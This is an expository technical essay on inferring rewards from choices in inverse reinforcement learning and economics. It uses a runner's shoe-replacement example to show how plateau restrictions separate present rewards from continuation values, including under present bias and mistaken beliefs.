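Softmax choices reveal more than perfect ones. Someone who always takes the best action shows only which action that is, while a softmax chooser's probabilities also show how much better it is. This advantage depends on the softmax formula being correct.

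Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer often doesn't need to remove the ambiguity. It matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. If a machine will plan in the same environment with the same δ, unknown potentials won't cause wrong actions.

### What if we don't know how the person plans?

So far the observer has known how the person turns rewards into choices, apart from the value of δ. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer without this knowledge. They call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*, which includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only behaviour has to infer the planner and the reward together.

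This is impossible without further assumptions, because for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behaviour given that reward. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Under such a planner, the runner would buy shoes by a fixed routine, regardless of what they like or dislike.

Two of their other constructions are relevant to the confound. The first combines a greedy planner, which considers only immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. This is a myopic explanation like the one at the start of this section. The second reverses both the planner and the reward. For example, a runner who dislikes worn shoes and plans well makes the same choices as a runner who loves worn shoes but always plans to get as little of what they love as possible.

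More experiments can rule out some of these explanations but not others. The earlier example of a running club that promises everyone a new pair next month would identify the myopic runner, who wouldn't react, but not the reversed runner, who behaves like the original one in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does, some reward that fits the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

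#### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, so it is natural to do the same here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so a program for the planner and reward needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The greedy explanation is close to this minimum because it consists of the behaviour and a few extra lines. A reasonable explanation would have to be more complex because it must also specify which of the person's choices were mistakes. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes another line or two, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the reasonable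 one.

This argument is partly informal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as one.

#### What assumptions would be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that it can't get from observation. Several researchers have tried to keep these assumptions weak. Evans and colleagues specify a few possible biases in advance, including myopic planning, and infer from a person's behaviour both which biases the person has and what the person wants. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) instead try to learn the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions behind work of this kind. One is that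 people are close to noisily rational, and the other is that the observer can learn how people plan from examples in which the reward is already known.

If the observer knew from another source that the first step of wear costs 0.5, they could calculate the runner's δ in the same way as for straight-line wear. They could then use it to infer the replacement cost and perhaps to interpret the runner's other choices, if the runner applies the same δ to them.

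Assuming that people are nearly rational is less useful here. It rules out the reversed runner and the one who buys by routine, but the myopic runner and the forward-looking one both do as well as they can by their own values. Rationality gives us a reason to prefer the forward-looking explanation only if we consider it a mistake to ignore next month. That is another normative assumption, about δ itself.

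### Counting the future twice

If an observer infers a reward using some δ and a machine then plans for that reward with the same δ in the same environment, the machine will reproduce the person's choices even if δ is wrong. An observer who mistakes a forward-looking person for a myopic one can therefore find no errors in tests.

The trouble starts when the machine looks further ahead than the observer assumed the person did. Suppose that a company fits a one-period softmax model to the runner's purchases, with the reward for replacing shoes set to zero. The inferred rewards for keeping them are the log odds, 1.253, 0.500 and 0. The company then gives these rewards to a planner with a δ of 0.9. Solving the Bellman equation gives these replacement probabilities:

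| | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runner's own choices | 0.222 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| Planning with δ = 0.9 on the myopic reading | 0.316 | 0.540 | 0.660 |

The average pair would last 2.2 months instead of 2.7, so the runner would get through about 27% more shoes.

The planner counts the future advantage of new shoes twice. At d = 3, the present advantage of keeping the shoes and the future advantage of replacing them cancel out for the runner. The company sees only the total, zero, and records it as the difference in present reward. The planner then adds its own estimate of the future advantage, 0.66, although the zero already included that advantage.

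Even with the reward for replacement set to zero, the company would have reproduced the runner's choices if it had used δ = 0.9 in both the inference and the planning. Replacing shoes costs the same at every duration, so setting that reward to zero only shifts all the rewards by a constant.

The error can also change which rule a machine selects as best. Suppose a machine buys the runner's shoes and ignores the passing taste shocks. With the true rewards and a δ of 0.9, the best rule is to replace shoes when they reach d = 3. The runner then loses an average of 0.74 a month to wear and purchases. With the myopic reading and the same δ, the best rule appears to be replacing them at d = 2, but under the true rewards the runner would lose an average of 0.87 a month.

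Some myopic readings don't lead to double counting. The reward log P(a|s) also fits a myopic runner, but a softmax planner given this reward reproduces the runner's choices for any δ. As noted earlier, this reward gives every state a value of zero, so the planner has no future value to add. The two rewards differ only by log p(d), which depends on the state but is the same for both actions. This difference doesn't affect a myopic agent's choices, but it makes one state more attractive than another to a planner that looks ahead.

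The opposite mistake is to treat a short-sighted person as someone who looks far ahead. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person on a grid who can see at most four steps ahead and goes to a small nearby reward without knowing about a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the person considered both will conclude that the smaller reward must be worth nearly as much. In the paper's simulations, which included random decision problems and a driving task, the observer inferred rewards far less accurately when it assumed the wrong kind of planning than when it knew about the person's biases.

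### When the environment changes

The reward log P(a|s) is safe in the original environment but useless for predicting what happens in a new one. Because the choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, this reward gives every state a value of zero whatever the transition probabilities are. A planner with this reward therefore imitates the original choices however the transitions change. If the running club promised a new pair next month, this planner would still replace worn shoes half the time, but the real runner would do so only 33% of the time.

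Potential shaping alone would not cause this kind of error. If the extra reward δh(s′) − h(s) is recalculated for whatever state comes next, it cancels in any environment with the same δ. But an observer who has inferred a single number for each state and action doesn't know how much of that number depends on where the action leads, so can't adjust it when the same action leads to a different state.

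Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, the learned reward could have any average value in the new environment for every state and action whose transition probabilities change. For instance, shoes at d = 1 always move to d = 2 if the runner keeps them, so the runner's choices contain no information about the reward for a pair that falls apart in its first month. If a new model of shoe sometimes does that, the learned reward for that outcome depends entirely on the algorithm's defaults.

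Generative adversarial imitation learning, a real algorithm, has failed in a similar way. It trains one network to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a machine's, and rewards the machine when the network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. This reward depends on how often the expert visits each state, and therefore on the transitions in the training environment. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged ant. After training with this method, the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. With another method, which tries to separate the shaping from the reward, the ant learned to crawl.

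### Which predictions survive

An observer who can't identify the reward may still be able to predict some effects of a change. Rawat and Rust credit this result to Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) and to van der Laan and colleagues (2026). They also warn that other predictions, about both behaviour and welfare, can depend heavily on the restrictions the researcher chose.

The shoe example shows where the line falls. The table gives three explanations of the same choices, with the predicted percentages of runners who would replace shoes at d = 1, 2 and 3:

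| What changes | Dislikes wear, δ = 0.9 | Dislikes wear, myopic | Doesn't mind wear, likes replacing old shoes, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22, 38, 50 | 22, 38, 50 | 22, 38, 50 |
| Buying costs 0.5 more this month only | 15, 27, 38 | 15, 27, 38 | 15, 27, 38 |
| Buying costs 0.5 more from now on | 16, 29, 41 | 15, 27, 38 | 16, 29, 41 |
| Everyone gets a new pair next month | 15, 23, 33 | 22, 38, 50 | 29, 52, 64 |

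A one-month surcharge raises the log odds of keeping the shoes by 0.5 whatever the runner's discount factor δ, because it doesn't affect any continuation value. The observer can therefore predict its effect without knowing the reward or δ.

To predict the response to a permanent surcharge, we also need to know δ, because a forward-looking runner reacts less than a myopic one when waiting doesn't avoid the higher price. But the prediction doesn't depend on the potentials, and the first and last columns agree. If two rewards differ by potential shaping, adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they still produce the same choices.

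This argument works only if the size of the change is known in units of reward. A percentage change would also multiply the shaping. If buying becomes 10% more costly for the runner in the first column, the cost rises from 1.73 to 1.90 and the runner buys less. The runner in the last column gets a reward of 0.575 for replacing a worn pair, so scaling that reward up by 10% would make buying more attractive.

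The club's promise changes the transitions. Depending on which of the three explanations is right, the share of runners who replace worn shoes might fall from 50% to 33%, stay the same or rise to 64%.

Predictions about welfare vary in the same way. If replacement always costs the same, the value of being at duration d is a constant minus log p(d) for every δ. A runner whose shoes are at d = 3 would therefore gain 0.81 from having new ones instead, whether the runner is forward-looking or myopic, and the observer doesn't need to know which. A runner who enjoys replacing old shoes would lose 0.64 from the same change, because it delays that pleasure. An observer who doesn't assume a constant replacement cost therefore can't tell whether a gift of new shoes would make the runner better or worse off.

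## Can the same kind of restriction resolve the confound in inverse reinforcement learning?

The argument behind the plateau restriction requires only softmax choice and different states that lead to equally good futures. Nothing in it is specific to worn goods, so it should work for other agents too. The general condition below comes from applying the plateau argument to the softmax formula, not from a published paper.

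### The general condition

Take two actions, a and b, that are both available in two states, x and y. Write EV(x,a) for the expected value of the state that follows action a in state x. With σ set to 1, the log odds of choosing a over b in state x are

L(x) = r(x,a) − r(x,b) + δ[EV(x,a) − EV(x,b)]

Subtracting the same expression for state y gives

L(x) − L(y) = [r(x,a) − r(x,b)] − [r(y,a) − r(y,b)] + δ{[EV(x,a) − EV(y,a)] − [EV(x,b) − EV(y,b)]}

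The observer can calculate the left-hand side from the choice probabilities. On the right, everything about the future is inside the curly brackets, whose contents are zero if a and b each lead from x and y to value-equivalent states. If the next state depends partly on chance, each action must lead from x and y to each group of value-equivalent states with the same probability. Only present rewards are then left on the right. The observer doesn't need to know δ, because value-equivalent states have equal values at every δ.

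Three comparisons from earlier sections satisfy this condition:

| | State x | State y | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Shoes at d* | Shoes at d* − 1 | Keep: shoes on the plateau | Replace: new shoes |
| Temporary promotion | Brand j on promotion today | No promotion today | Buy j: last brand is j | Buy k: last brand is k |
| Switching costs | Last bought k | Last bought j | Buy k: last brand is k | Buy j: last brand is j |

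In each case, the difference between x and y affects today's reward but makes no difference from the next period on.

Other cases may arise when an agent's reward depends on its present situation and its last few decisions. If two histories differ only in the oldest of these decisions, any given action leads to the same state from both, because the oldest decision is then no longer one of the last few. Comparing the agent's choices after the two histories therefore shows how that decision affects the present reward.

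For example, shoe wear levels off at d = 3, so the runner's reward depends only on whether they bought shoes at either of their last two decisions. A runner at d = 2 bought at the older of the two, and a runner at d = 3 or more bought at neither. The last step of wear, from d = 2 to d = 3, is therefore the effect of the oldest decision that still affects reward. More recent decisions will also affect next month's reward, so their effects remain mixed with continuation value.

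### Value-equivalent states and bisimulation

Computer scientists study value-equivalent states for a different reason. Many decision problems have too many states to solve, and merging equivalent states makes them smaller. The formal term is *bisimulation*, which comes from the theory of concurrent programs. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give the definition that Givan, Dean and Greig adopted in 2003. It divides states into groups so that two states are in the same group exactly when, for every action, they have

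- the same present reward
- the same probability of moving into each group

If several divisions meet this definition, bisimulation is the one with the largest groups.

States in the same group have equal values, by the same copying argument that showed this for shoes on the plateau.

Ferns and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the groups by starting with all states in one group, splitting it wherever rewards or transitions differ, and repeating until nothing changes. For the shoes, the rewards first separate d = 1, d = 2 and d = 3 or more. Keeping any pair with d = 3 or more leads back to that group, and replacing always leads to d = 1, so no group splits further.

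In the earlier example, the shoes stay the same from d = 3 to d = 10 and then fall apart. The first round puts d = 3 to d = 10 in one group because their current rewards are equal. But keeping a pair at d = 10 leads to a ruined pair, which has a different reward, so the next round separates d = 10, the round after that separates d = 9, and so on down to d = 3.

In these terms, the observer needs two states that have the same transitions but different rewards, at least for the two actions compared. Shoes at d = 2 and d = 3 qualify, but shoes at d = 1 and d = 2 don't, because keeping them leads to different groups.

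The procedure starts from known rewards, which an observer in inverse reinforcement learning lacks. The observer therefore has to assume which states are equivalent before knowing what any of them is worth. For the last brand bought, this assumption is only about transitions, and records of states can confirm it, but for a plateau it is also about rewards.

Choices can disprove that assumption but generally can't prove it. Value-equivalent states must produce the same choice probabilities, but states with very different values can produce the same probabilities too. For example, someone may choose tea over coffee equally often in a warm room and a cold one but much prefer the warm room. As shown earlier, this problem doesn't arise with the shoes, because replacing them has the same total value at every duration.

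#### When states are only nearly equivalent

Ferns and colleagues consider exact equivalence too strict for practical use, because a tiny change in an estimated probability can separate two states that were in the same group. They propose measuring the distance between states instead. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this version:

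distance(s,t) = max over a of [ |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + δ × distance between the next states ]

If the next state is uncertain, the last term is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing up the possible next states. The difference in value between two states can't exceed the distance between them, even with the smoothed maximum.

For the shoes, this limits the error from assuming a plateau too early. Replacing leads to the same place from any duration, so the distance between two neighbouring durations comes entirely from keeping. This distance is the next step of wear plus the discounted steps after it. If shoes never improve with age, the error in the supposed last step therefore can't exceed the total wear still to come, for any tastes and any δ.

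If the observer estimates a last step of 0.5 and is confident that at most 0.05 of wear remains, the true step is between 0.45 and 0.5. This bound is less helpful when wear halves each month, because the remaining wear is always as large as the step being measured. An approximate plateau can still be good enough if the observer has some reason to believe that little wear remains.

### What the comparison recovers

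For the runner's worn shoes, the comparison gives −0.5, so keeping the shoes becomes 0.5 less rewarding relative to replacing them. To attribute this change to wear, the observer still has to assume that replacement always costs the same, which makes replacement a kind of anchor action.

Rewards that are the same in both states cancel, so we can't recover the cost of replacement from the comparison. Rewards that are the same for both actions also cancel, which is a serious limitation for inverse reinforcement learning, where many methods assume that the present reward depends only on the current state. Under that assumption, a and b always bring the same present reward, so every valid comparison gives zero.

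If σ is unknown, the observer learns reward differences only as multiples of σ. The ratio of two such differences doesn't depend on σ, so a known price lets the observer express rewards in dollars. If a surprise one-month discount of $20 lowers the log odds of keeping the shoes by 0.4, a dollar is worth 0.02 in log odds, and the last step of wear is worth $25. An agent that always takes the best action has no finite log odds, so the method can't measure its rewards.

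The discount factor δ has dropped out of the comparison, so the observer can't learn it from the comparison. To recover δ or the rest of the reward, the observer needs an assumption about the reward's shape. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each valid comparison then gives one linear equation in the weights. With enough independent equations, the observer can solve for every weight that affects the comparisons, without knowing δ. Straight-line wear up to a plateau is the simplest case, with one feature and one equation.

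After learning the weights, the observer can infer δ from the comparisons in which the future does not cancel, as with the runner. But this works only if the features are right. If they leave out something the agent cares about, the observer will attribute its effect to other features or to δ.

### One demonstrator or many

The observer can use the formula for L(x) − L(y) directly if one agent provides a long enough record. Cao and colleagues point out that counting choices is then enough. The share of visits to a state in which the agent chooses action a converges to the probability of a in that state, as long as the agent keeps returning to every state. The observer calculates the log odds in each state and subtracts. The observer doesn't need paired histories, because one agent has only one set of lasting tastes.

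In the runner's case, though, the observer would need about 2,600 monthly decisions, or 220 years of records, to estimate the last step of wear with a standard error of 0.1. Robots, laboratory animals and people using software make decisions much more often, so the same number of decisions would take less time to record.

Pooling short records from different agents brings back the earlier sorting problem, in which infrequent buyers own most of the old shoes. Suppose half the runners pay 1.73 and half pay 4, and each contributes the same number of months. The pooled replacement rate is 29% at d = 2 but 25% at d = 3 or more. Subtracting the log odds gives a last step of −0.21, although the true step is 0.5 for every runner.

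Subtracting within each person, using the paired histories, fixes this. In both histories for the last step, the runner faces d = 1 twice, d = 2 twice and d = 3 once. The histories differ only in that the runner buys at d = 2 and keeps at d = 3 in one, and does the opposite in the other.

In another environment, the observer must find two histories that contain a similar swap and otherwise pass through equivalent states. This is easy with shoes because buying a pair always returns the runner to d = 1. If nothing in an environment resets the state like this, the equal-continuation condition may hold without any suitable pair of histories existing. The observer then needs a long record from each agent.

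### Hunger that levels off

Suppose that a mouse decides every hour whether to stay in its nest or go out for food. Going out costs 2.5 in reward and leads to a meal 80% of the time. A meal relieves hunger at once. Otherwise the mouse feels hungrier until four hours after its last meal, when hunger levels off. With an hourly δ of 0.9, solving the model gives:

| Hours since last meal | Discomfort from hunger | Probability of going out | Log odds of staying |
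|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 55% | −0.20 |
| 4 or more | 2 | 65% | −0.60 |

If a mouse at three or four hours stays in, it will be on the plateau an hour later. If it goes out, there is an 80% chance that it will have just eaten, and otherwise it will be on the plateau. Each action therefore leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities from either starting point.

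Between these two states, the log odds of staying fall by 0.4. Going out relieves hunger only 80% of the time, so we divide by 0.8 and get 0.5, the true size of the last step of hunger. If we treated the mouse as myopic and divided the earlier falls by 0.8 too, we would get 1.23 for each of the first two steps, whose true sizes are 0.5 and 1. If the mouse makes one decision an hour, estimating the last step with a standard error of 0.1 would take about nine months.

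A temporary danger can serve the same purpose as a promotion. Suppose an owl calls. Calls are so rare that the mouse doesn't plan for them, and a call gives it no information about the next hour. If the call lowers the chance of going out at four hours from 65% to 45%, the log odds of staying rise by 0.8. The call therefore lowers the mouse's reward for a trip by 1.6 times as much as the last step of hunger adds to its discomfort. This ratio doesn't depend on σ or δ. But the comparison fails if an owl that has called is likely to stay nearby, because staying in then leads to a different future than it would have without the call.

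The timing of rewards also matters. Suppose food relieved hunger only from the next hour on. The mouse would be equally hungry this hour whether it went out or stayed, so hunger would affect its choice only through the future. The log odds would already be equal at three and four hours. An observer who used this to locate the plateau would put it an hour too early, and would attribute the fall in log odds between two and three hours to present hunger, when it would be due entirely to continuation value. An observer can use equal log odds to locate the plateau only if they also know that one action has the same total value in every state, as replacing shoes does.

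Whether hunger levels off depends on the timescale. It may level off over an evening, but a mouse that goes without food for days loses weight, and its condition keeps getting worse.

### A habit that never quite fades

The condition can fail completely when the effects of past choices accumulate. Suppose a person enjoys coffee more the stronger their habit is. Each day the strength of the habit falls by 20%, and drinking a cup adds 1. If two people start with habits of different strength and then make the same choices, the difference between their habits will shrink but never reach zero, so they will never be in the same state.

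Comparing people whose habits are almost equally strong doesn't help. As the difference between their habits shrinks, its effects on present reward and on continuation value shrink in proportion. With a δ of 0.9, the effect on continuation value could be more than twice as large as the effect on present reward, however small the difference.

A plateau in the reward doesn't help either. Suppose that strengthening a habit beyond 2 adds nothing to the enjoyment of coffee. People with habits of 3 and 4 then enjoy today's cup equally. But after two days without coffee, their habits have fallen to 1.92 and 2.56, and the first person enjoys coffee less than the second. The shoes were different because a pair on the plateau stays there until the runner replaces it, whereas a habit can fall back below 2.

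Aguirregabiria describes a habit of this kind, which each purchase strengthens and time weakens, as more realistic than a model in which only the last purchase matters. The paper leaves how to identify it with fixed effects to further research. It also mentions an alternative in which habit depends on how often the person chose a product in their last few purchases. That version does satisfy the equal-continuation condition, because the oldest purchase eventually drops out of the count. The observer would recover only the effect of that oldest purchase, and only if a purchase really does stop affecting habit once it drops out.

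### Can learned rewards respect such a restriction?

Researchers who study animals have started to infer rewards that depend on the past. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models a mouse as switching between hidden goals, such as finding water or going home. Under each goal, the mouse's reward depends on its last L states as well as its action. On simulated data and two sets of recordings of real animals, the model did better than versions without this dependence on history.

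The model of Ke and colleagues already has the structure that the condition requires. If two histories differ only in the oldest of the L states, any given action leads from both to the same next history with the same probabilities. The chance of switching goals is also the same, because it depends only on the current goal and location. Therefore, within each goal, the effect of the oldest state on the relative reward of two actions doesn't depend on δ. Ke and colleagues don't use this fact, and they don't estimate the discount factor.

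*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers rewards that change over time by subtracting a continuation value from what the model has learned about behaviour. That continuation value depends on the discount factor δ, so a different δ would give different rewards for the same animal.

Other methods represent memory as a *reward machine*, a small diagram of nodes in which events move the agent between nodes and the reward depends on the current node. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such machines from expert behaviour. A reward machine can keep a record of an event forever, so having few nodes does not guarantee that differences between histories will eventually stop affecting the reward.

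*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) notes that several machines can explain the same behaviour, and defines the minimal machine as the one with the fewest nodes. Preferring a smaller machine wouldn't separate the myopic runner from the forward-looking one, because both need the same three nodes, one each for d = 1, d = 2 and d = 3 or more.

No published method in inverse reinforcement learning appears to use a plateau, or forgetting in general, to separate present rewards from continuation values. Recent work on identifying rewards uses other restrictions. For example, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that the discount factor and the reward for one anchor action in each state are known.

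#### Building the restriction into a neural network

A neural network may not learn a plateau even when the true reward has one. If it receives the exact duration as an input, it can give slightly different rewards and values to shoes at d = 3 and d = 4, and the choice data may not prevent this. The simplest remedy is to replace every duration above d* with d* before passing it to the network, so that the network receives the same duration everywhere on the plateau.

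The restriction must apply to the network's estimate of the future as well as to its reward. Rawat and Rust describe adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that let the simulated ant crawl after losing the use of two legs. It learns a reward g and a potential h, and combines them as

g(s,a) + δh(next state) − h(s)

Rawat and Rust warn that when rewards depend on actions, a change in g can offset a change in h, which mixes present payoffs with anticipation of the future. Limiting the duration in both networks partly separates the two. After training, the combined expression should equal the log probability of each action, up to the scale σ. When we compare keeping and replacing at d* − 1 and d*, the h terms cancel because each action leads to states with the same h. The last step of wear in g must then match the choices for any assumed δ. The earlier steps in g can still absorb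 continuation value.

If only g had the restriction, h could still differ between d* and d* + 1, and the last step in g could be wrong even with a perfect fit. Replacing durations above d* also makes the network treat them as equivalent whether or not they are, so setting d* too low causes the same error as before.

This restriction is harder to impose on a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of all its past inputs. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) uses a recurrent network instead of a fixed window of past states to infer which goal an agent is pursuing. Such a network can respond to events from long ago, but two histories that differ in an early event may never produce exactly the same summary. Unless the network is designed to discard old information, the observer can at best test whether the summaries become close enough for the difference in continuation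 value to be small.

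## Does the separation survive if people are present-biased or wrong about the future?

The argument for the plateau assumed that people discount at a constant rate and know what lies ahead. Many don't discount at a constant rate. In an example from Richard Thaler that Abbring and colleagues retell, most people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but the same people prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Both choices offer a second apple for one more day's wait, so no single discount factor explains both preferences.

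### Changing one's mind when the time comes

Economists usually describe such people with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which puts an extra weight κ, between 0 and 1, on everything after the present. (Most papers write β for κ.) If r₀ is this month's reward, r₁ next month's and so on, the person maximises

r₀ + κ(δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …)

When κ = 1 this is ordinary discounting, and when κ is below 1 the person is *present-biased*. Delaying a reward from this month to the next then multiplies its value by κδ, while each further month of delay multiplies it by δ alone.

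Suppose κ is 0.7 and δ is 0.9, and buying shoes costs a runner 1.7 in the month of purchase and brings 2 in the month after. A month ahead, the purchase is worth 0.63 × (−1.7) + 0.567 × 2 = +0.06, so the runner plans to buy. When the month arrives, it is worth −1.7 + 0.63 × 2 = −0.44, and the runner doesn't buy. A runner with κ = 1 would want to buy at both times.

Present-biased people's behavior also depends on whether they foresee changing their minds. A *naive* person expects to stick to today's plan, while a *sophisticated* person correctly predicts the change. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership: joining costs 1, exercising in the next period costs 16, and the benefit one period later is 30. They use hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t periods away has weight 1/(1+t). Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth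 −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person therefore joins but never exercises, while a sophisticated person doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the *resolute* person, who joins and then exercises because they keep to their original preferences.

### Why the last step of wear is still correct

The following derivation extends the plateau argument to any of these ways of discounting. It does not come from a published paper.

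Let w(t) be the weight a person gives to a reward t months away. Let K_t(d) be the reward the person expects t months from now after keeping a pair of duration d, and let N_t be the reward they expect after replacing it, which is the same at every duration. Under softmax choice with σ = 1, the log odds of keeping are

D(d) = c − f(d) + w(1)[K₁(d) − N₁] + w(2)[K₂(d) − N₂] + …

Now compare durations d* − 1 and d*. If the runner keeps either pair, it will be on the plateau next month. As long as the runner expects to behave the same way everywhere on the plateau, K_t is the same for both pairs at every t. All the future terms then cancel, whatever the weights, leaving

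D(d*−1) − D(d*) = f(d*) − f(d*−1)

Naive people meet this condition because they expect to follow the best plan, and two pairs on the plateau present them with the same problem. For sophisticated people it is an extra assumption. The earlier proof let the owner of an older pair copy the decisions of someone with a newer one, but a sophisticated runner can't make their future self copy those decisions. If there is a known last month, working backwards from it shows that choices are the same across the plateau. Without a last month, Abbring and colleagues prove that a sophisticated person has at least one consistent way to behave, but not that there is only one. A runner could then treat the sixth month as a deadline only because they expect to treat it as one. To rule this out, we have to assume that behaviour depends only on what affects present and future payoffs.

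The table gives the log odds of history A against history B, as defined earlier, for runners who pay 1.73 and whose shoes lose 0.5 a month until d = 3:

| Runner | Replacement rate at d = 1, 2, 3 | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9, no present bias | 22.2%, 37.8%, 50.0% | −0.753 | −0.500 |
| δ = 0.9, κ = 0.7, naive | 19.8%, 32.8%, 44.5% | −0.677 | −0.500 |
| δ = 0.9, κ = 0.7, sophisticated | 19.9%, 32.8%, 44.6% | −0.677 | −0.500 |
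| Looks one month ahead and no further, without discounting | 21.0%, 38.7%, 51.0% | −0.863 | −0.500 |

The comparison at n = 2 gives the true last step for all four. It would also do so for a population with any mix of them, so the observer doesn't need to know how many people are present-biased or how many realise it.

When the observer uses paired histories, the resolute person is an exception because the continuation values no longer cancel. This person counts delays from the day they made the plan, so the weight they give next month relative to this month changes as time passes. Histories A and B put the purchase in different months, so the person weights the continuation values differently in each.

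Present bias causes more trouble for estimating the discount factor than for the last step. Earlier, the observer could calculate δ from one long record by assuming straight-line wear. For either present-biased runner in the table, the same calculation gives about 0.58, which is neither δ (0.9) nor κδ (0.63). The record would not reveal the mistake, because a runner with no present bias, a δ of 0.58 and a replacement cost of 1.68 would make exactly the same choices as the naive runner.

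### When people are wrong about the future

The future terms cancel only if the runner *expects* the same future from both pairs, meaning the runner believes both will be equally worn from next month on.

Suppose that shoes stop getting worse at d = 3, but the runner doesn't believe it. Whenever they have a pair of that age or older, they expect it to feel 0.5 worse from next month on, and they never learn from being wrong. With a δ of 0.9 and a cost of 1.73, the log odds are −0.67 at n = 2 and zero at n = 3. The observer correctly places the plateau at d = 3 but reports a last step of 0.67 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.17 comes from the runner's mistaken expectation of further wear.

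The reverse mistake can be harmless. Suppose shoes keep getting worse after d = 3, but the runner believes they stop wearing at that point. The runner then expects the same future from keeping a pair at d = 2 as from keeping one at d = 3, so the comparison at n = 2 correctly gives the step between them. Wrongly expecting the price of shoes to double next year is also harmless if the runner expects it whichever pair they own. But a runner who thinks at every age that wear has just stopped expects the newer of two pairs to stay better than the older one, so the future terms don't cancel and the step looks too large.

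Forgetting can have the same effect as a false belief. A runner might feel the wear correctly but think that any pair past its first month is a month newer than it is. At d = 2 this runner expects to be at d = 2 next month, and at d = 3 expects to be at d = 3. The fall in continuation value now coincides with the last step of wear, so the comparison at n = 2 gives 0.753. Forgetting whether a pair is five or six months old would be harmless, because both ages are on the plateau.

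Inattention causes a different problem, because people who don't think about a purchase aren't making a softmax choice. Suppose the runner considers buying in 50% of months when the pair is at d = 2, 60% at d = 3 and 70% at d = 4, and otherwise keeps the pair by default. If the runner chooses as before whenever they consider buying, the observer would estimate the step from d = 2 to d = 3 as 0.61 and infer a further step of 0.23, from d = 3 to d = 4, that doesn't exist. Constant inattention also distorts the result, since a runner who considers buying in half of months at every d would appear to have a step of 0.36 from d = 2 to d = 3.

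People may also change as they gain experience. If the log odds of keeping a pair of any given age fall by 0.1 every calendar month, the comparison at n = 2 gives 0.64. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study the general problem of inferring a reward from someone who is still learning to pursue it. They consider learners whose average regret shrinks towards zero and learners who gradually approach softmax choice. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

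An observer can detect some of these errors by comparing frequent with infrequent buyers, as before. The runner who fears further wear appears to have a last step of 0.67 if buying costs 1.73, but 0.82 if it costs 4, because someone who rarely buys expects to put up with the old pair for longer. The observer can't tell from this difference whether the cause is a false belief or a misplaced plateau.

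Mistaken beliefs are a problem for reward inference generally. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, note that earlier methods for learning rewards from people's feedback on a robot assumed that those people understood how the robot's world works. When they don't, the inferred rewards can be wrong. Economists can sometimes estimate beliefs, but they have to assume something else to do so. According to Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, An and colleagues recover what people believe about future states by taking the discount factor as known, whereas Tsubota recovers how people discount by assuming that their beliefs are correct.

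### Can κ and δ be told apart?

Without restrictions on the reward, present bias makes it even harder to separate myopic from forward-looking valuations. Abbring and colleagues prove that for sophisticated people, every pair of κ and δ fits the choices perfectly with a suitable reward. Researchers therefore look for something that changes a person's future without changing the present reward.

Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, used this idea to study why about a quarter of American women in their fifties and early sixties had not had a recent mammogram. Their data came from a national survey that interviewed 7,021 women every two years. Suppose two women differ only in whether their mothers lived past 70. Fang and Wang assumed that a mammogram is equally unpleasant for both, but that their chances of staying alive and healthy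 differ. Any difference in their choices must then come from how they weigh the future.

For each two-year period, they estimated both δ and κ at about 0.72, and the κ that women expect to have in future at 0.9999. These estimates would make the women strongly present-biased and almost completely naive about their bias. In the model, the share of women having mammograms would rise from 76% to 78% if they foresaw their bias, and to 82% if they had none.

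These estimates also depend on Fang and Wang's doubtful assumption that health insurance affects only the future. Insurance can make a mammogram cheaper today, and if it does, the model's estimates of how women discount will partly reflect that saving.

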